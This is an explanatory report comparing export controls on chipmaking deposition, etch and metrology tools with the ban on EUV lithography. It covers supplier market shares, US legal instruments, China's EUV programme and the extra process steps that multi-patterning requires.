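# Deposition, etch and metrology tools as an export-control lever, compared with lithography

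## How a chip is made, which tools it takes and how exports are controlled

Chipmaking tools, officially called semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME), are the machines that process and measure silicon wafers in a chip factory, or fab. A few American, Japanese and Dutch companies build nearly all the advanced ones, and the governments of those three countries restrict their sale to China. The US government says it does so because advanced chips would strengthen China's armed forces, partly through artificial intelligence.

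The best-known export restriction is on lithography, the step that prints a circuit pattern on the wafer, and especially on the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A fab also needs machines to lay down thin films (deposition), cut the pattern into those films (etch) and check the result (metrology and inspection). The three governments restrict many of these machines too. The question is whether refusing to sell them holds China back as much as refusing to sell the scanner.

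Tools account for 70–80% of the $10–20 billion that a new fab costs, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an overview from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Prices for a single machine start at around $5–10 million and reach nearly $400 million for an EUV scanner.

### One layer, repeated hundreds of times

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 300 mm across in modern fabs, with room for many copies of the same chip. The fab builds the chips up one patterned layer at a time. A layer of wiring, for example, begins as a set of narrow trenches.

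A deposition tool covers the clean wafer with an insulating film, often tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre, nm, is a millionth of a millimetre). A machine called a track then spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, over the film and bakes it. Next, the scanner uses light to project the pattern from a plate called a mask onto the resist, moving across the wafer until it has exposed every chip. The light changes the chemistry of the resist where it lands. Back in the track, a developer liquid dissolves the exposed parts and leaves the rest as a stencil (some resists work the other way round). An etch tool then removes the film wherever the stencil doesn't cover it.

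The fab strips off the leftover resist, cleans the wafer and checks that the trenches are as wide as the design requires and line up with the layer underneath. If so, another deposition tool fills them with metal, a polisher grinds the surface flat, and the cycle repeats. Along the way, furnaces also heat the wafer and implanters shoot ions into it. An advanced chip often takes hundreds of cycles, as Fuller (2023) notes in an assessment of the US controls.

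Small failure rates compound over so many steps. For illustration, if each of 500 steps leaves 99.9% of the chips intact, the yield (the share of chips that work) is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. If each step leaves 99.99% intact, the yield is about 95%. This is why a tool that works in a laboratory can still be useless to a commercial fab.

### The tools and the companies that make them

Lithography tools determine how fine a pattern the fab can print, which depends largely on the wavelength of their light. An EUV scanner uses light of 13.5 nm. The machine produces this light by firing a laser 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin, and a series of near-perfect mirrors carries it to the wafer. This description comes from *Protecting the Foundation*, the House subcommittee testimony of McGuire (2025), who had worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department.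 The older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanner, which ASML and the Japanese company Nikon sell, prints with 193 nm light through water. DUV machines still pattern most layers of every modern chip. Where a layer is too fine for a single DUV exposure, a fab can use several (multi-patterning), which requires extra deposition and etch steps.

Deposition tools add material. Many feed gases into a chamber, where heat or plasma (an electrically charged gas) makes them react and leave a solid film. In atomic layer deposition (ALD), the film grows one atomic layer at a time, so it can coat the walls of a deep hole evenly. In epitaxy, the new material continues the crystal structure of the silicon below.

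Etch tools remove material, usually with plasma. They have to cut straight down at the same rate across billions of features and stop at the right layer. The hardest task is in memory chips, which need holes or trenches that are very deep for their width (high-aspect-ratio etch). For the deepest holes, some tools keep the wafer far below freezing (cryogenic etch). Fuller reports that the etch market doubled as the industry moved from 16/14 nm to 5 nm logic chips and from 64 to 192 layers in flash memory. The number of deposition steps has also grown as chips have advanced.

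Metrology tools measure dimensions, film thickness and the alignment of one layer with the next. Inspection tools detect defects on wafers and masks. Neither kind changes the chip. A fab could in principle run without them, but its engineers would have little idea which of several hundred steps had ruined a wafer.

Five companies sell about 80–85% of these machines by value worldwide. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated all five and published short profiles of them. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes mainly lithography tools. The three American companies are Applied Materials, which makes most types of tool except lithography and tracks; Lam Research, which concentrates on etch, deposition and cleaning; and KLA, which makes metrology and inspection tools. Tokyo Electron, in Japan, sells tracks along with etch, deposition and cleaning tools, so it competes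 with Lam and Applied Materials over much of their range. A Chinese fab that cannot buy an etcher from Lam may therefore be able to buy one from another supplier, whereas ASML is the only supplier of EUV scanners.

### Which chips count as advanced

The controls deal with three kinds of chip. Logic chips, such as the processors in phones and AI data centres, perform computations. DRAM holds the data that a processor is working on. It stores this data as electric charge in tiny capacitors and loses it when the power goes off. NAND flash keeps its data without power. In its modern form, 3D NAND, the memory cells are stacked in many layers.

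Makers of logic and DRAM have improved their chips largely by shrinking features, which depends most on lithography. Makers of 3D NAND improve theirs mostly by adding layers, which depends most on deposition to build the stack and etch to cut holes through it.

The US definition of an advanced chip determines which Chinese fabs face the strictest rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, sets that definition. Under BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, as of August 2026, a logic chip is advanced if it is made at the 16/14 nm node or a smaller one, or if its transistors are non-planar, meaning that they rise from the surface (as fins, for example) instead of lying flat. "Node" is the industry's label for a generation of manufacturing technology and only loosely a measurement. NAND is advanced at 128 layers or more, though McGuire's testimony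 mistakenly gives 144.

BIS has changed its test for DRAM. In October 2022 it set the threshold at a half-pitch (half the distance from one line of the pattern to the next) of 18 nm or less, a figure many summaries still use. In December 2024 it switched to properties of the finished chip: a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

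The new cell-area limit closely matched the old 18 nm half-pitch limit. A DRAM cell in the usual layout covers about six squares, each one half-pitch wide, and 6 × 18² is 1,944 square nanometres, or 0.0019 square micrometres. BIS then revised the numbers again, and DRAM now counts as advanced if its cell is smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, if its density exceeds 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or if each die has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that join stacked memory dies. By the same arithmetic, 0.0026 square micrometres corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nm, so "18 nm or below" is still a fair shorthand, though the current rule covers somewhat more.

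### What makes a tool a chokepoint

A chokepoint is an input that a country needs, cannot make itself at comparable quality and volume, and can buy only from suppliers that governments can bar from selling to it. Four tests help to judge how well a given tool fits this definition.

One factor is the number of suppliers. It is the easiest to count but perhaps the least informative on its own, because a buyer refused by three suppliers is no better off than a buyer refused by the only one. Having more suppliers does raise the chance that one of them will sell.

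It is harder to judge whether the buyer has an adequate substitute. The substitute could be a Chinese machine, an older foreign one, or a different method, such as using several DUV exposures in place of one EUV exposure. It must work in volume production at a cost and yield the fab can accept, so a prototype does not qualify. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an early 2023 analysis from a Washington think tank, reports that the Chinese lithography company SMEE had a prototype of a dry DUV scanner, a simpler machine than the immersion kind, but had not reached the price, reliability or performance that a commercial fab needs.

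Fabs rely on toolmakers to maintain the machines they have already bought, as the House Select Committee points out, and McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV scanners running without ASML's help. When a tool needs this kind of support, governments can put pressure on fabs that bought it years ago. A ban on tools that don't need it affects only future purchases, so a buyer who stockpiled in time can ignore the ban for a while.

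The last test is whether cooperating governments have authority over the suppliers. The October 2022 controls covered eleven types of advanced tool that had no foreign substitute. CSIS estimated that China would probably have needed decades to replace what American companies had stopped selling if it worked alone, but might have needed as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

Dutch and Japanese companies had mostly stayed out of these markets because competing with the American leaders would have cost billions for a small share. An American ban gives foreign rivals a reason to enter, because they could sell to the whole Chinese market without American competition. Their governments can block such sales, known as backfill. A country that restricts exports alone therefore risks weakening its own chokepoint.

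### The legal instruments

US export controls work through licences. A company that wants to ship a controlled item applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which reviews the application under a stated policy. Approval is possible under a "case by case" policy, while a "presumption of denial" is in practice a ban.

The Entity List names organisations to which sellers may not send controlled goods without a licence. This makes the controls precise, but a listed chipmaker can evade them by buying through an unlisted company. The House Select Committee found Chinese companies doing this. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to extend the restrictions automatically to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed entities. It suspended the rule that November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January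 2027.

Under a country-wide control, anyone who wants to ship a certain kind of tool to China needs a licence, whoever the customer is. This leaves fewer loopholes than controls on specific buyers, but it suits only tools that are specific to advanced chips, unless a government is willing to cut off ordinary chipmaking as well. Many etchers, deposition tools and cleaning machines work equally well for old and new generations of chips.

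For general-purpose tools that are not under country-wide control, the United States relies on an end-use control. BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* require a licence for any item under US jurisdiction if the exporter knows that it is going to a restricted use, which includes production at an advanced Chinese fab. CSIS gives the example of SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, under the rules in early 2023. Licence applications for any kind of American tool faced a presumption of denial if the tool was going to SMIC's 14 nm fabs. Its 28 nm fabs could still buy general-purpose tools, but not the advanced types under country-wide control.

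The arrangement depends on the seller knowing where a machine will end up. According to Fuller, SMIC exploited this by ordering equipment nominally for its older fabs when only its advanced Shanghai fab could plausibly have used it.

Both kinds of control would have limited force if they stopped at goods shipped from America. Through the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), the United States also claims jurisdiction over certain goods that foreign companies make abroad. The regulation, as BIS publishes it, gives three routes by which a foreign chipmaking tool can fall under US law:

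- The tool is the direct product of specified American technology or software.
- A plant made the tool with essential equipment that is itself such a product.
- The tool contains a part that came out of a plant of that kind.

The third route has the widest reach. American tools are so common in the world's fabs that BIS presumes every integrated circuit has passed through at least one of them (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, 2024). Nearly all modern chipmaking tools contain integrated circuits, so on the American reading a single control chip inside a Japanese etcher is enough to bring the whole machine under US jurisdiction.

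The 2024 rule applies this reasoning in two ways. It covers a short list of advanced tools bound for any buyer in China, and a much wider range of tools only when the transaction involves a company that BIS has marked on the Entity List for its part in advanced chipmaking.

The FDPR gives the United States jurisdiction over Tokyo Electron's and ASML's machines, but the companies mostly do not need an American licence to ship them from Japan or the Netherlands. BIS largely exempted shipments from a list of partner countries, including these two, whose governments can control the same tools themselves. McGuire wants Washington to suspend the exemptions until the allies match the American restrictions in full.

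The US-persons rule regulates what Americans do, even when the goods involved fall outside US export jurisdiction. Under *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, an American person or company needs a licence to ship such goods to an advanced Chinese-owned fab, help others ship them there, or install, maintain or repair them on site.

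The rule exempts individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in listed partner countries, provided the company is not majority-owned from China. An American engineer at Tokyo Electron can therefore keep servicing Japanese machines in China, but would need a licence to do the same job for a Chinese toolmaker at an advanced fab. The exemption does not cover American companies themselves, and McGuire reports that all of them stopped on-site and remote support at advanced Chinese fabs.

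Beyond these instruments, Washington depends on other governments' laws. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the multilateral forum for such controls, decides by consensus among more than forty members, including Russia, so new restrictions on China have little chance there. Japan and the Netherlands instead use their own national control lists. According to McGuire, these match the American list of tools under country-wide control, but Japanese and Dutch companies can still send many less advanced tools to advanced Chinese fabs and, for the most part, keep their engineers working in those fabs.

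## Who supplies each class of tool

The number of governments that must cooperate for an export ban to work depends on where the sellers are based, which varies a good deal by class of tool. One Dutch company makes every EUV scanner. American and Japanese companies sell most of the world's etch tools. In two large classes of deposition tool, China already ranks second, behind the United States.

The most detailed public figures come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It uses a database compiled by the market-research firm TechInsights, which asks toolmakers for their revenue and fills the gaps with public information and modelling. CSET's latest update, *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), puts Chinese companies' shares of world sales in 2025 at 12.6% for chemical mechanical planarization (the polishing step), 10.2% for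 etch and clean tools, 9.8% for deposition and 0.2% for lithography. Their biggest gains over the year were in ion implanters (2.8 percentage points) and deposition (2.4 points).

Foreign companies still make about 90% of the world's etch and deposition sales. But each category includes many different machines, and the suppliers vary by machine.

### Shares by type of tool

The figures in the table below differ in age. The 2024 figures come from CSET's earlier analysis, published in July 2025. Those for several narrower tool types date from about 2021 and come from Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, an article for CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory. The EUV entry comes from TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, and the entry for tracks comes from Envalith, a Japanese investment-research company. The source for metrology and inspection is Castellano's *KLA Is Gaining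 Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs* (2026). A dash marks a missing figure.

| Type of tool | Leading firms | US share (%) | Japanese share (%) | Chinese share (%) | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2025 |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon (Japan) | 0 | 9 | 0 | c. 2021 |
| Tracks | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | – | at least 91 | – | 2025 |
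| Dry etch, all kinds | Lam, Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 59 | 29 | 11 | 2024 |
| Dry etch of conductors | Lam, Applied Materials (US) | 84 | 16 | – | c. 2021 |
| Dry etch of dielectrics | Tokyo Electron (Japan), Lam (US) | 36 | 60 | – | c. 2021 |
| Chemical vapour deposition | Applied Materials, Lam (US) | 78 | – | 7 | 2024 |
| Physical vapour deposition | Applied Materials (US), NAURA (China) | 86 | – | 10 | 2024 |
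| Atomic layer deposition | ASM International (Netherlands) | – | – | under 1 | 2024 |
| Tube-based diffusion and deposition | Kokusai, Tokyo Electron (Japan) | – | 84 | – | c. 2021 |
| Rapid thermal processing | Applied Materials, Veeco (US), Mattson (US, Chinese-owned) | 90 with Mattson | – | – | c. 2021 |
| Metrology and inspection | KLA, Applied Materials (US) | at least 84 | – | – | 2025 |

Chemical vapour deposition grows a film from reacting gases. Physical vapour deposition knocks atoms off a solid target and onto the wafer. Tube-based tools treat a batch of wafers in a furnace, while rapid thermal processing heats a single wafer for a very short time. The table has no row for epitaxy. The last row covers wafer inspection, mask inspection, and the measurement of overlay (how well layers line up) and feature size.

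Supply differs widely within the etch class. Conductor etchers cut silicon and metal, while dielectric etchers cut insulating films. Based on figures from about 2021, a US ban without Japan's participation would have removed 84% of the supply of conductor etchers but only 36% of the supply of dielectric etchers. Tokyo Electron, the largest seller of dielectric etchers, would have continued to sell them. The United States therefore needed Japan's cooperation for both types, but much more for dielectric etchers.

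American companies are so far ahead in chemical and physical vapour deposition that allied cooperation adds less to export controls. CSET ranks China second in both, with 7% of world sales in chemical vapour deposition and just over 10% in physical vapour deposition in 2024. NAURA, a Chinese company, therefore makes the main alternative to American machines for physical vapour deposition. Its share of that market rose from 1% to 10% in five years, while Japan's fell by four percentage points.

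Japan matters most in tube-based tools, where Kokusai and Tokyo Electron had 84% of sales, and in tracks, without which any scanner is of little use. Outside lithography, Dutch firms had 11% of the deposition market in 2024, largely through ASM International, which is separate from ASML and specialises in ALD and epitaxy.

Some lesser-known tool markets are as concentrated as EUV lithography. Lin reports that two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam, made all the world's electrochemical coating tools, which plate copper wiring onto wafers. The US government could have cut off the whole supply, as the Dutch government can with EUV. But a high market share alone does not create a chokepoint. Japan had 88% of the market for wafer handlers, the robots that move wafers, but Lin points out that these are relatively simple machines and that firms in five other countries, including China,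 already made them.

### What a revenue share hides

The market totals combine older tools with newer ones. Chinese companies had 7% of the deposition market in 2024, but less than 1% of its most advanced segment, atomic layer deposition (ALD). Their largest gain in deposition over the previous five years, 13 percentage points, was in tools for semiconductors other than integrated circuits. In lithography, SMEE had 4% of sales of i-line machines, which use longer-wavelength light than any DUV scanner and serve older generations of chips. These sales do little to help a fab make advanced processors.

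A large share can also amount to few sales if the market is small. China and Japan each had 35% of sales of dry stripping tools, which remove leftover photoresist, but that whole market was worth about $300 million in 2024, compared with about $18.5 billion for dry etch.

Market shares for a whole class of tools can hide a step that only one firm serves. ASML has about 83% of all lithography sales, according to the House Select Committee, and the other 17% or so goes to Nikon and Canon, mostly for older machines. Neither of them makes EUV scanners, so a buyer refused one by ASML has no other supplier. KLA's average share of metrology and inspection may likewise combine steps that have several suppliers with steps that have no alternative to KLA.

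By number of machines, Chinese tools made up about 35% of the equipment installed in China's fabs in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier, as Wang (2026) reports in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. By value, their share was only about 23%. The 35% and 23% figures come from the Chinese analysis firm Jiwei, and both appear in 이 (2026), *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, an article in a South Korean trade newspaper.

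If the two percentages describe the same purchases, the average Chinese machine cost about 55% as much as the average foreign one, since (23 ÷ 35) ÷ (77 ÷ 65) ≈ 0.55. Part of the difference must come from lithography, where the machines are very expensive and nearly all foreign. The rest could come from Chinese suppliers charging less for similar tools or concentrating on simpler ones, but the percentages aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

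World shares also understate Chinese suppliers' progress in China, the market that the controls are meant to affect. According to McGuire, Chinese toolmakers had 3.2% of world sales in 2023 but 14% of sales in China. CSET's data do not record where each tool was sold, so Chinese suppliers' share of the home market in each class can only be estimated roughly. Yole Group, a French market-research company, values the Chinese equipment market at $46.7 billion in 2025, and TechInsights puts the world market at $136.2 billion, so China buys about a third of the total. If Chinese toolmakers sell almost entirely at home and China buys about a third of every class of tool, their 10.2% of world sales in etch and clean would be about 30% of Chinese demand, their 9.8% in deposition would be about 29%, and their share in lithography would be less than 1%.

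These numbers are crude because China has bought unusually large amounts of some tools, but the gap between 30% and 1% is too wide for that to explain. A Chinese fab that loses its foreign supplier of etchers can often switch to a domestic company it already buys from, while a fab that loses ASML has almost no domestic alternative.

Market shares also depend on how a company's nationality is defined. Lin's 90% American share in rapid thermal processing includes Mattson Technology, which is based in the United States but has belonged to the Chinese state-backed investor Beijing E-Town since 2016. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer*, which presents CSET's data online, assigns sales to the country where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to its documentation. CSET's newer analysis accordingly counts Mattson as Chinese. Mattson was also the leading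 supplier of dry stripping tools, so much of China's 35% share of that market belongs to a Chinese-owned company based in the United States. The US government can still control what Mattson ships from American soil, but it has less power over what Mattson's owner learns.

KLA is far ahead in metrology and inspection, but any claim that it controls "three quarters" of the field depends on how the field is defined. Castellano, who has sold research on the equipment industry for decades, gives KLA 73.8% of the market in 2025, up from 72.6% the year before, with Applied Materials next at 9.8%. He values the market at $12.9 billion, while Yole Group estimates more than $18 billion. Castellano's figures imply KLA sales of about $9.5 billion, which would be only 53% of Yole's market. The Henry Fund (2026), a student-run investment fund at the University of Iowa, puts KLA's share at 60%.

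CSET warns against inferring technical ability from its numbers. Sales lag behind innovation, because a fab may test a new machine for a long time before it buys many. The data also leave out tools that a conglomerate builds only for its own use. Both would make Chinese capability look lower than it is, though a prototype or an in-house machine may work too poorly for anyone else to want it.

### Do allied companies have all of the advanced market?

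McGuire told Congress that the five leading toolmakers had 100% of sales of metrology and inspection tools, and of advanced machines for mask-making, lithography, etch and deposition. If he was right, the non-lithography controls would resemble the EUV ban in that no seller would be outside the reach of the three governments.

*中国半导体设备*, a study by Dai, Cui and Ma for the brokerage Bernstein, estimates that Chinese companies met about 10% of China's demand for process control (metrology and inspection) in 2025. Their sales grew by 63% that year, so they were already selling these tools in 2024, and the claim about metrology and inspection is wrong as he put it. China is about a third of the world market, so 10% of its demand is roughly 3% of world sales. This figure is derived from two other estimates, but it is the closest available estimate of China's world share in process control to compare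 with CSET's figures for etch and deposition.

So foreign companies probably have about 97% of process control rather than McGuire's 100%, which is still a stronger position than they have in etch or deposition. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* supports this comparison, describing Chinese etch, deposition and polishing tools as replacing foreign ones rapidly while metrology and inspection make steadier progress.

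The five companies' share is lower than the foreign share, which also includes other suppliers such as Nikon, a seller of immersion scanners. This matters little for export controls as long as the other suppliers are in countries that cooperate, but agreements with the five companies' governments have to cover smaller toolmakers in those countries too.

Whether foreign firms hold the entire advanced market depends on what counts as advanced. In lithography, foreign firms supply all EUV scanners. The House Select Committee also found in 2025 that no Chinese company had yet produced a commercially viable DUV scanner.

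Etch is less clear. Lin notes that the Chinese company AMEC makes dry etchers for the 7 and 5 nm production lines of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in logic chips. Those lines are well beyond the American threshold for advanced chipmaking, so if every tool on them counts as advanced, the 100% figure is false. But TSMC does not use AMEC's machines for the finest features, such as complex transistor structures. If only the tools for the hardest steps count as advanced, McGuire may be right about etch.

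The narrow definition is more useful for judging what a fab loses under a ban, because a production line needs every step to work. The broad definition is better for judging how quickly Chinese suppliers might catch up, because a company whose etchers work every day on a 5 nm line has already met the reliability standards of the industry's most demanding customer. SMEE has never done this in lithography.

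### One seller compared with two

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each seller's percentage share. A market with one seller scores 10,000 (100²), while one with a hundred equal sellers scores 100. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, according to their 2023 merger guidelines.

EUV lithography scores 10,000. For dielectric etch, Lin gives Tokyo Electron 60% and Lam 36%:

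60² + 36² = 3,600 + 1,296 = 4,896

The unnamed sellers hold the remaining 4% and can add at most 4², or 16, so the index is about 4,900. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same score, here about two. Immersion lithography, where ASML has 91% and Nikon has 9%, scores 8,362. Based on Castellano's shares, metrology and inspection scores between about 5,550 and 5,700, depending on how the smaller companies divide the rest of the market.

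All of these markets are extremely concentrated by antitrust standards, and customers have little bargaining power over price. But a government that wants every seller to refuse a customer needs the cooperation of only one company and, in practice, one government for EUV, while for dielectric etch it needs two governments, either of which can undo the ban by lifting its own restrictions.

Suppose, for illustration, that each government has a 90% chance of keeping its ban in place in any given year, whatever the other does. The chance that a ban lasts five years without a break is then 59% if it depends on one government and 35% if it depends on two. In reality, the governments' decisions affect one another. Washington can press Tokyo to keep its ban, which improves the odds, but the profit from backfilling the other country's banned sales worsens them.

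The index has a further weakness for this purpose: it gives very little weight to small sellers, and in these markets the small sellers are often Chinese. Treating each country as one seller in the 2024 data for dry etch gives

59² + 29² + 11² = 3,481 + 841 + 121 = 4,443

China contributes 121 points, less than 3% of the total. Yet AMEC and NAURA hold nearly all of its 11%, and no allied government can order either company to refuse to supply a Chinese fab.

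## The ban on EUV scanners and SMIC's 7 nm chips

The Dutch government can stop all sales of EUV scanners to China by itself, and it has done so since 2019. No other chipmaking tool faces a ban this complete, so the EUV ban is the benchmark for controls on etch, deposition and metrology tools. The ban has kept the scanners out of China, but SMIC was still making 7 nm chips by 2022. A fab can replace one EUV exposure with several on an older immersion DUV scanner if it has enough etch, deposition and metrology tools.

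### How the Netherlands withheld the licence

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV scanner, worth about $150 million, to a customer in China. ASML never named the customer, but press reports identified it as SMIC. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. US rules at the time covered a foreign-made machine if American parts made up more than 25% of its value. The Commerce Department audited the scanner and found that its American content was below that threshold.

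Washington therefore had to persuade the Dutch. Defence officials from the two countries met several times from late 2018, and in June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, the Americans gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June. The Dutch government did not renew it in the eight weeks it normally takes to consider a renewal, and in January 2020 ASML was still waiting for an answer to a new application.

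ASML maintains that no EUV scanner has reached China since. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, feared one had. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any part specially designed for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*).

According to Lithos Graphien (2023), a pseudonymous engineer with decades in the chip industry, writing in *Litho World & Commerce*, the American case for the ban rested on a belief that only EUV could produce 7 nm chips in volume. The ban targeted logic chips. DRAM makers were then several generations away from needing EUV, though many have since adopted it, and 3D NAND makers do not need it.

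### How EUV does on the four tests

ASML, the only seller of EUV scanners, has only one supplier of optics, Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany. Zeiss makes the mirrors for EUV scanners and the lenses for DUV scanners under an exclusive arrangement. ASML tells investors in its *Strategic report* for 2025 that Zeiss's capacity limits how many scanners it can build, and that losing Zeiss would in effect put it out of business. A Chinese rival would have to match both companies.

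Governments have firm authority over the sale of EUV scanners. ASML needs a licence for them under Dutch law, and it says American law is a further constraint.

The ban on EUV scanners took effect before the first delivery to China, so Chinese fabs could not stockpile them as they later did with DUV scanners. Because China has no EUV scanners to maintain, dependence on the maker's engineers is not a factor.

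That leaves the question of substitutes. China could build its own EUV scanner or find a way to do without one.

### China's EUV programme in 2026

Engineers in Shenzhen, including former ASML employees, completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). By December 2025 it was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip. Its builders salvaged parts from older ASML machines and used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. They have struggled most to obtain optics like those from Zeiss. The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

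The light source is also well short of what a fab needs. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) describes two teams working on it. One, led by ASML's former head of light-source technology, Lin Nan, converts 3.42% of laser energy into usable EUV light, while a commercial machine needs to convert about 5.5%. The other, at the Harbin Institute of Technology, has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 watts for ASML's production sources.

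In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source that it says contains 90% Chinese parts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the source produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. ASML's sources are 40 times as powerful, so with everything else equal, each exposure would take 40 times as long with the Langdao Silex source.

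Forecasts for the whole machine vary widely. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV scanner within a decade. That doubt is compatible with the 2030 target, since a prototype could produce a few working chips long before a fab could run on copies of it. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips came in 2019. China may need less time because it knows the technology works and can take apart pieces of it, but even half of ASML's 18 years, counted from early 2025, would end in 2034.

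### How an immersion scanner can replace one EUV exposure

The finest pattern a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a formula named after the physicist Lord Rayleigh:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can handle, and k₁ reflects how much blur the fab can tolerate. For immersion scanners, Lithos Graphien puts the lowest usable k₁ at 0.27. With a wavelength of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35, the half-pitch is about 39 nm and the full pitch about 77 nm, which engineers usually round up to 80 nm. A standard EUV scanner can reach a pitch of 26 nm in one exposure, according to *Circuit-Guided Exploration of Design Rules and Manufacturing Options for Advanced Technology Nodes* (2026).

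Several layers of a 7 nm chip fall between those two limits. *Benchmarking of EUV lithography line/space patterning versus immersion lithography multipatterning schemes* (Raley, Mack and colleagues, 2018) lists a pitch of 40 nm for the finest wiring and about 30 nm for the transistor fins. A fab without EUV has two main ways to make such layers.

One method, called litho-etch, divides the pattern among several masks. In triple litho-etch, the scanner prints a third of the features, widely spaced, and an etcher cuts them into a hard mask, a tough film that stores the pattern. The fab then applies new resist, prints the second third in the gaps and etches again, then repeats these steps for the last third. Each exposure has to land within a few nanometres of its intended place, because any shift changes the gaps between neighbouring features. Raley and colleagues expected the first 7 nm processes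 to use this method for contacts and vias, the small vertical connections between layers.

The other method, self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP), turns each printed line into four. Raley, who worked at Tokyo Electron, and her colleagues tested a version that starts from lines at a pitch of 120 nm:

1. The scanner prints the lines in resist.
2. An ALD tool coats them evenly with a thin film, over the tops, down the sides and across the gaps.
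3. An etcher cuts straight down, removing the film from the tops and gaps but leaving it on the sides. A second etch removes the original lines. Each line leaves two thin walls behind, so the pitch is now 60 nm.
4. Another etch copies the walls into the layer below, which creates a new set of lines.
5. The fab repeats the coating and the two etches of step 3 on these lines, which brings the pitch down to 30 nm.
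6. A last etch copies the result into the hard mask.

The thickness of the ALD film sets the width of the lines, so the scanner does not have to align four sets of lines precisely with one another. In effect, the fab relies on precise deposition and etching instead of precise lithography. If the film or the etch is slightly off, the gaps between the lines come out alternately too wide and too narrow. This fault, called pitchwalking, can impair a chip's speed, power efficiency and signals, according to Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning*.

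SAQP can reach a pitch of 20 nm, finer than a single standard EUV exposure allows, but it makes only long parallel lines. A circuit needs lines that stop and start, so the fab has to cut them with further exposures. Raley and colleagues count two cuts for the finest wiring, for a total of three immersion exposures, whereas EUV prints the lines and their ends together. For a tighter wiring layer at the 5 nm node, the Belgian research centre imec described an immersion route that uses three further exposures in addition to SAQP.

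### Counting the steps for one layer

The table below counts the steps needed to get one complete pattern into the hard mask. The SAQP column follows the sequence above, with two cuts that each take one exposure and one etch. It assumes one alignment measurement after every exposure.

| Steps for one layer | One EUV exposure | Triple litho-etch | SAQP with two cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner exposures | 1 | 3 | 3 |
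| Depositions of spacer film | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Etches | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Alignment measurements | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Of the eight etches in SAQP, two shape the side walls, two remove the old lines, one copies the pattern partway, one copies it into the hard mask, and two make the cuts. A fab may combine some of them in one visit to a machine. The count excludes the resist coating that a track must apply before each exposure, and steps that vary from fab to fab, such as cleaning and line-width checks.

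A 7 nm chip has about twelve layers that need multi-patterning. If EUV could have printed all twelve in one exposure each, making them with triple litho-etch instead adds 24 exposures, 24 etches and 24 alignment measurements to every wafer. Using SAQP and two cuts adds 24 exposures, 24 depositions, 84 etches and 24 alignment measurements. Real processes mix these methods with a simpler double-patterning version of SAQP, so they probably add between 24 and 84 etches.

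The extra steps also reduce yield. If each one ruins 0.1% of the chips, the 132 additional exposures, depositions and etches in the SAQP case would ruin about 12% of them.

A fab that loses access to EUV needs more and better etch, deposition and metrology tools for the same output, so the EUV ban and controls on those tools reinforce each other. If a government blocks EUV sales but allows sales of the other tools, the fab still has an expensive workaround. Blocking the other tools too can close off that workaround, unless the fab can buy them elsewhere. This exception matters a great deal because Chinese companies already sell etch and deposition tools in volume.

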